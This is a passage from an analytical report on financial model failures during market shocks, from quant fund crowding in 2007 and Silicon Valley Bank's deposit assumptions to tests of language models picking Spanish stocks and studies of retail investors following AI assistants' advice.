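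Some banks rebuilt their models instead. In August 2020, *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, 2020) described modellers who were adding other measures of income alongside unemployment. This would have improved the forecasts for 2020, because household income includes government payments. Income should also be a sounder input generally, since people repay loans out of it. But earlier data could have helped little with this choice. *Credit card loss forecasting* (2024) used monthly account records from the largest US card banks for 2008 to 2018, which include a deep recession but no relief on the scale of 2020. A model fitted to those years had little chance to learn that unemployment and household income could rise together.

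### What relief would change in another recession

All the US results come from a single recession, and some come from only a few lenders. The ten lenders that left the platform between 17 and 25 March faced the same frightened investors and the same news, so their exits are far from independent. Khoei's cutoffs come from two car lenders.

Relief also makes it hard to know which results would recur. In a recession with little government help, the loss models' forecasts might be roughly right, and a bank that had learned from 2020 to cut them by 70% would be badly short of money. The approval models could do better, because credit scores would not be artificially high, or worse, because more of the applicants who lost their jobs would default.

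The Kabbage bond that had traded at about 6% of its face value was back at 90% by mid-July, so the worst of the funding freeze lasted only a few months. In a recession as long as that of 2007–09, a freeze could last much longer and put more lenders out of business, but the survivors would have time to retrain their models before the recession ended.

China's relief policies differed from those in the United States. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a study of China by Bao and Huang, which found that delinquency on fintech loans tripled after the outbreak while delinquency on bank loans did not change significantly. The difference may come from the type of loan rather than the models that approved it, because the fintech loans had fixed repayments and the bank loans were flexible credit lines.

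## Investment and bank treasury models in real market shocks

Government relief in 2020 hid much of what the pandemic would have done to borrowers. Investment losses are easier to see because markets price investments every day. In three episodes, the record is good enough to trace losses to a model's assumptions: August 2007 for quantitative share-trading funds, March 2020 for funds and automated advisers, and March 2023 for Silicon Valley Bank. The March 2020 episode is the only one in which a firm said that its failing models had been trained on past data. Machine learning has no known role in the other two.

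### Quantitative funds in August 2007

Many quantitative funds were market-neutral. They bought shares their models rated as cheap and sold short an equal value of shares rated as expensive, so that market-wide movements cancelled out. The remaining profit was small, and the funds borrowed to increase it. Their models assumed that the two groups of shares would keep behaving as they had in the past, regardless of who else was trading them.

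In the week of 6 August 2007, these funds lost heavily while the S&P 500 rose by about 1%. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30%, and Goldman and other investors put $3 billion into it.

Funds keep their holdings secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), simulated a strategy that anyone could calculate from public prices. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

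weight of share i = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return)

N is the number of shares. This rule uses no machine learning, but it still reproduced the pattern of losses. The table gives its daily returns with positions worth two and eight times the fund's capital.

| Date | $2 of positions per $1 of capital | $8 of positions per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
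| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With the higher borrowing, the strategy lost a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept its positions through Friday ended down about 7%, but one that cut them on Thursday missed the rebound.

The rebound is also the main clue to the cause. If bad news about the companies had moved the prices, they would probably not have recovered in a day. Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere, and that the sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. In a later paper, they found signs in records of individual trades that the selling had begun in July, and that traders who normally step in as buyers withdrew from 8 August onward. This explanation fits the evidence well, but nobody has publicly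 identified the first seller.

### How similar models make a shock worse

Crowding means that many investors hold the same positions and would sell them for the same reasons. A fund that keeps $8 of positions for each dollar of capital has to reduce them by $8 for every dollar it loses, mostly by selling. Its sales lower prices, so the other funds lose money and have to sell too.

Suppose each dollar of selling costs the group λ dollars on the positions it still holds, and each dollar lost leads to s dollars of selling. The losses then form a series that adds up to

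total loss = first loss / (1 − s × λ)

At s = 8 and λ = 0.05, the total loss is 1.7 times the first loss. At λ = 0.10 it is five times the first loss, and from λ = 0.125 selling keeps causing more selling until outside buyers arrive or the funds have nothing left to sell. λ rises with the share of the market the group holds, so a strategy becomes more dangerous as more funds adopt it.

An ordinary backtest can't show this effect, because it assumes that the model's trades wouldn't have changed prices. Lower profits can make crowding worse. The average daily return of Khandani and Lo's strategy fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006, before trading costs, so a fund that wanted to keep its old returns had to borrow more.

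### Funds and automated advisers in March 2020

Renaissance Technologies is one of the most successful quantitative investment firms, but its largest fund for outside investors lost about 19% in 2020, according to Bloomberg, while the S&P 500 returned about 18.4% including dividends. In a letter to clients that September, the firm wrote that models trained on historical data could be expected to perform abnormally in such an abnormal year. It told investors that the funds had too little protection against a falling market in March and too much during the rebound, because the models had overcompensated for the crash. The replayed language-model agents made much the same mistake when they sold near the low and bought back in late.

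Models that learn from historical data are machine learning in the broad sense, but Renaissance doesn't publish its methods, so outsiders can't tell which kind it used. Its explanation is also hard to check, and the firm has an interest in blaming an unusual year. Its Medallion fund, which is closed to outsiders and trades much faster, gained 76% in the same year. The problem was therefore not a general failure of the firm's approach, and trading speed may have mattered a lot.

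Automated advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront choose a mix of index funds based on a client's answers to a questionnaire, then rebalance it by fixed rules when prices move. The core portfolio rules come from standard portfolio theory, not machine learning. They assume that safe bonds will hold or gain value when shares fall.

Government bonds failed to cushion a fall in shares between 9 and 18 March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 12.7% while the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 0.54% to 1.18%, which cut the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 6%. A portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in such bonds lost about 10%, compared with 7.6% if the bonds had kept their value. Investors were selling even their safest assets to raise cash, and the Federal Reserve had to buy very large amounts of bonds to calm the market. The cause of the extra loss is clear from market prices, but the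 extra loss was modest, and most of what these clients lost came from their shares.

*Judge Me on My Losers* (Liu, Yang and Wen, 2023) found that investors who used an automated adviser lost less in the crash than those who made their own decisions. People choose whether to use an automated adviser, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of this result.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

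A bank's treasury department manages its cash, bonds and funding. One of its main tools is a model of the economic value of equity, which is the value of the bank's assets minus the value of its liabilities, and of how that changes with interest rates. As an approximation:

change in value = −(duration of assets × assets − duration of deposits × deposits) × rise in rates

Duration measures, in years, how sensitive a value is to interest rates. It's fairly easy to calculate for a bond. For deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, someone has to estimate how long the money will stay and how soon customers will demand more interest.

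Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets with a duration of four years, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of equity. The table shows the effect of a three-percentage-point rise in rates.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in economic value |
|---|---|
| Four years | $1.0 billion |
| Two years | $6.5 billion |
| Zero | $12.0 billion |

The bank's bonds are the same in each row. A change in one assumption takes it from nearly safe to insolvent.

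The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had repeatedly broken its internal limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022, as rates were rising, the bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. The review found this change poorly supported because the deposits were new, there was little historical data, the customers were unusual, and higher rates normally lead depositors to withdraw money sooner. The bank also removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose. When it failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, it switched to less conservative assumptions for those tests too.

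By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that day.

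None of this involved machine learning. This case is the best documented of the three because supervisors could read the bank's internal papers, although the Federal Reserve was also judging itself. Its review mostly blames the bank's managers and board, and partly blames supervisors who acted too slowly. Managers had a warning from the original model, but they changed the model instead of the balance sheet. Even with a perfect deposit model, 94% of the bank's deposits would still have been above the insurance limit, many of them from technology companies whose owners talked to one another.

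### Why recorded failures mislead

Cases like these are not a reliable basis for estimating how often models fail. Suppose 1,000 models go through a crisis and 50 fail. If journalists and regulators write up 80% of the failures but only 1% of the successes, the record will contain 40 failures and about 10 successes. Failures will make up about 80% of the recorded cases, even though only 5% of the models failed.

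Studies that follow a whole group of users avoid this problem, and some report gains. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned annual abnormal returns 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points higher than those that did not. Smaller, younger and less active hedge funds had no significant gains. The figures are not specific to a crisis, but they are an example of gains that news reports would seldom cover.

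It is also hard to measure from case histories how much of a loss the model caused. In August 2007, Khandani and Lo's rule would have lost about 7% in three days instead of 25% if the fund had borrowed less. Researchers cannot precisely separate the effect of the models from that of the borrowing, because they cannot observe the same week with the same models and less debt.

### The Spanish regulator's live test

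*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), by two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity from April 2025 to January 2026. On the first trading day of each month, the researchers asked the models to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index, the Ibex 35. For each set of scores, a simulated portfolio held the five highest-scoring shares and shorted the five lowest until the end of the month. Look-ahead bias was impossible as long as the models gave their scores before the month's prices existed.

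They prompted the models in three ways. The first was a simple request like one a casual investor might make. The second specified twelve financial measures and their weights. In the third, a person then checked the answers and corrected mistakes. The table shows averages across the four models. The information ratio is the average monthly return above the index, divided by the volatility of that excess return.

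| Way of asking | Monthly return above the index | Information ratio | Shares classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.35% | 0.06 | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 2.24% | 0.58 | 57.9% |
| Instructions and human correction | 3.04% | 0.68 | 57.1% |

The result for simple requests, which matters most for ordinary users, is indistinguishable from zero. The other results look impressive, but they cover ten months, which leaves a standard error of about 0.32 on a monthly information ratio. If all 12 combinations of model and prompt were worthless and independent, the best would still be expected to reach about 0.52 by chance. The best here reached 0.89, which is higher but doesn't rule out luck.

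The human corrections raise another doubt because they sometimes continued after the first trading day, when the reviewers could already have seen some of the month's prices. The reviewers were supposed to use only earlier information, but people can't easily disregard prices they have just seen. Oddly, the corrections raised returns without raising the share of companies that the models classified correctly.

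One answer mistakenly used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, for the Spanish travel-technology firm Amadeus. Others wrongly treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign. In one case a model gave every bank the same score of 0.85, which would be a serious fault in a banking crisis, when investors most need to tell strong banks from weak ones. Errors became less common over the ten months but hadn't disappeared by January 2026.

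Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also split the test into two periods and found that performance improved in the second with every prompting method. DeepSeek's average monthly return above the index rose from 0.64% to 3.2%, and its accuracy from 52.6% to 58.5%. They attribute this to newer versions of the models, which may be right, but the 2.6-point rise in excess return could easily be due to chance or to a market that suited the model better. DeepSeek's excess returns had a monthly volatility of roughly 5%, so the difference between two five-month averages has a standard error of about three percentage points.

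The test period included a real shock. On 2 April 2025, the day after the first portfolios began, the US government announced much higher tariffs, and the S&P 500 fell 12% in four trading days. But the researchers give no separate result for April, and their design couldn't have shown much about panic selling. They didn't ask the models whether to sell everything, and they next questioned them in May, after markets had recovered much of the loss. The portfolios also held equal amounts long and short, so in a market-wide fall, gains on the short positions would largely offset losses on the long ones.

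### Investors with an AI assistant

Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied what investors did with advice from an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini. The US wealth-management platform Mezzi introduced the assistant in November 2024. Baldinger, an unpaid contractor for Mezzi, matched investors' questions and the assistant's answers with the investors' later trades and holdings. Investors adopted the assistant at different times, so the study could compare changes in adopters' behaviour with changes over the same months among people who hadn't adopted it yet.

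After adoption, investors put 7.6 percentage points more of their new purchases into index funds instead of individual shares. This reduced their "return loss" by 0.43 percentage points a year, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified investors. Baldinger uses the term for the expected return that investors give up by being poorly diversified for the risk they take. These figures are estimates of expected returns, not gains investors have already made.

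*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) gives two reasons to think that the AI assistant influenced what people bought, even if some took it up just when they'd decided to invest more sensibly. First, adopters' purchases showed no earlier drift towards index funds. Second, purchases shifted when the platform changed the hidden instructions that go to the model with every question. In December 2025 it began encouraging the model to name specific investments, and the share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33%. That share fell to 6% when the platform reversed the change in January. The fund share of purchases rose by eight points after the first change and fell by eight after the reversal. This is good evidence that people follow the advice. Investors also acted within ten trading days on 36% of answers that recommended buying, but this is weaker evidence because some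 would have bought the investment anyway.

Mezzi's assistant was already running when the market fell in April 2025, but the main results average over the months after adoption and do not measure the effect during that fall separately. They also mainly cover what people bought, whereas in a crash it matters most whether they sell. Better diversification protects an investor against the collapse of one company, but an index fund falls with the market. Someone who moved from a few shares into an S&P 500 fund in 2007 would still have lost over half of that money by March 2009.

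Researchers could answer the question directly with records like Mezzi's, by comparing the sales of people with and without the assistant between 3 and 8 April 2025. They could make the same comparison for the sharp fall in AI shares that *Market Pros Split on AI Selloff* (Thoelcke, 2026) reported on 2 November, but that fall came too late for either study.

### Could users of a few chatbots sell together?

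If a million investors make independent mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) points out that correlated mistakes put the whole market at risk. Investors' mistakes could become correlated if they take advice from the same few language models.

The recommendations are alike. Gupta reports that 54% of the assistant's recommendations were for a single Vanguard fund that holds nearly the whole US stock market. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The resulting portfolios were undiversified and made up of large companies whose shares had recently risen, which the models chose mainly by how much media attention they received. The two findings seem to conflict, probably because the models recommend famous companies when asked for shares but usually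 suggest an index fund when asked a general question.

Access to current information may not help. In *One Size Fits None*, each portfolio covered more kinds of assets when models could search the web, but three of the four models also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

These two kinds of similarity carry different risks. If many investors hold the same popular shares, their selling could push those shares down together, much as in 2007. If they hold a fund that covers the whole market, their selling spreads over thousands of companies and moves each one less, but a diversified investor has no other group of shares to turn to for protection.

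Crowding depends on selling as well as on similar holdings. The funds of 2007 had to sell because they had borrowed. A household that owns an index fund outright doesn't have to sell when the fund falls, so s in the formula above can be zero. It becomes positive only if the chatbot recommends selling or the household needs the money. In the replay of the 2020 crash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold roughly $4 of shares for every dollar they lost, about half the rate of a fund with eight times its capital in positions. If chatbots advised households to sell at that rate, and households did, having no debt would offer much less protection.

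Some evidence suggests that chatbots would give calmer advice. *The Double-Edged Mind* describes an online experiment with 374 people in which those with a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested. But it also found that chatbots strengthen confirmation bias, and a frightened investor may want confirmation that selling is right.

Evidence from real markets is still mostly correlational. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) used records from a large Chinese AI platform and found that the tone of its answers about a share moved with that day's abnormal return. The answers may have influenced trading or simply repeated the market's mood, and either would be unhelpful in a crash. The study also linked AI use to lower liquidity, which means that a given amount of selling moves the price further. *ChatGPT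 can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) found that small investors' trades around company results have looked more like those of large institutions since ChatGPT's release. This may reflect better-informed trading, but it also leaves fewer people to take the other side of a trade.

The followers are probably still too few to repeat August 2007. Klement (2026), in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, notes that AI-driven investing doesn't yet make up a major share of trading, which keeps λ small. Using several models would also make a repeat less likely, because they differ in how much risk they take. In the replay of 2022, their average market exposure ranged from almost none to 0.58.

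The Mezzi experiment suggests that changing an AI's instructions can crowd customers into the same trades faster than many people asking it the same question. One company rewrote one set of instructions, and its customers' purchases shifted within weeks. A large platform that added a risk warning during a crash could unintentionally prompt many customers to sell on the same day. How quickly they sold would depend on whether a person has to approve each trade. Brokers differ in how much they let AI do. According to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*, the German bank Scalable Capital has connected live accounts to outside AI models, Robinhood confines the AI to a separate account, and Interactive Brokers lets it give advice only.
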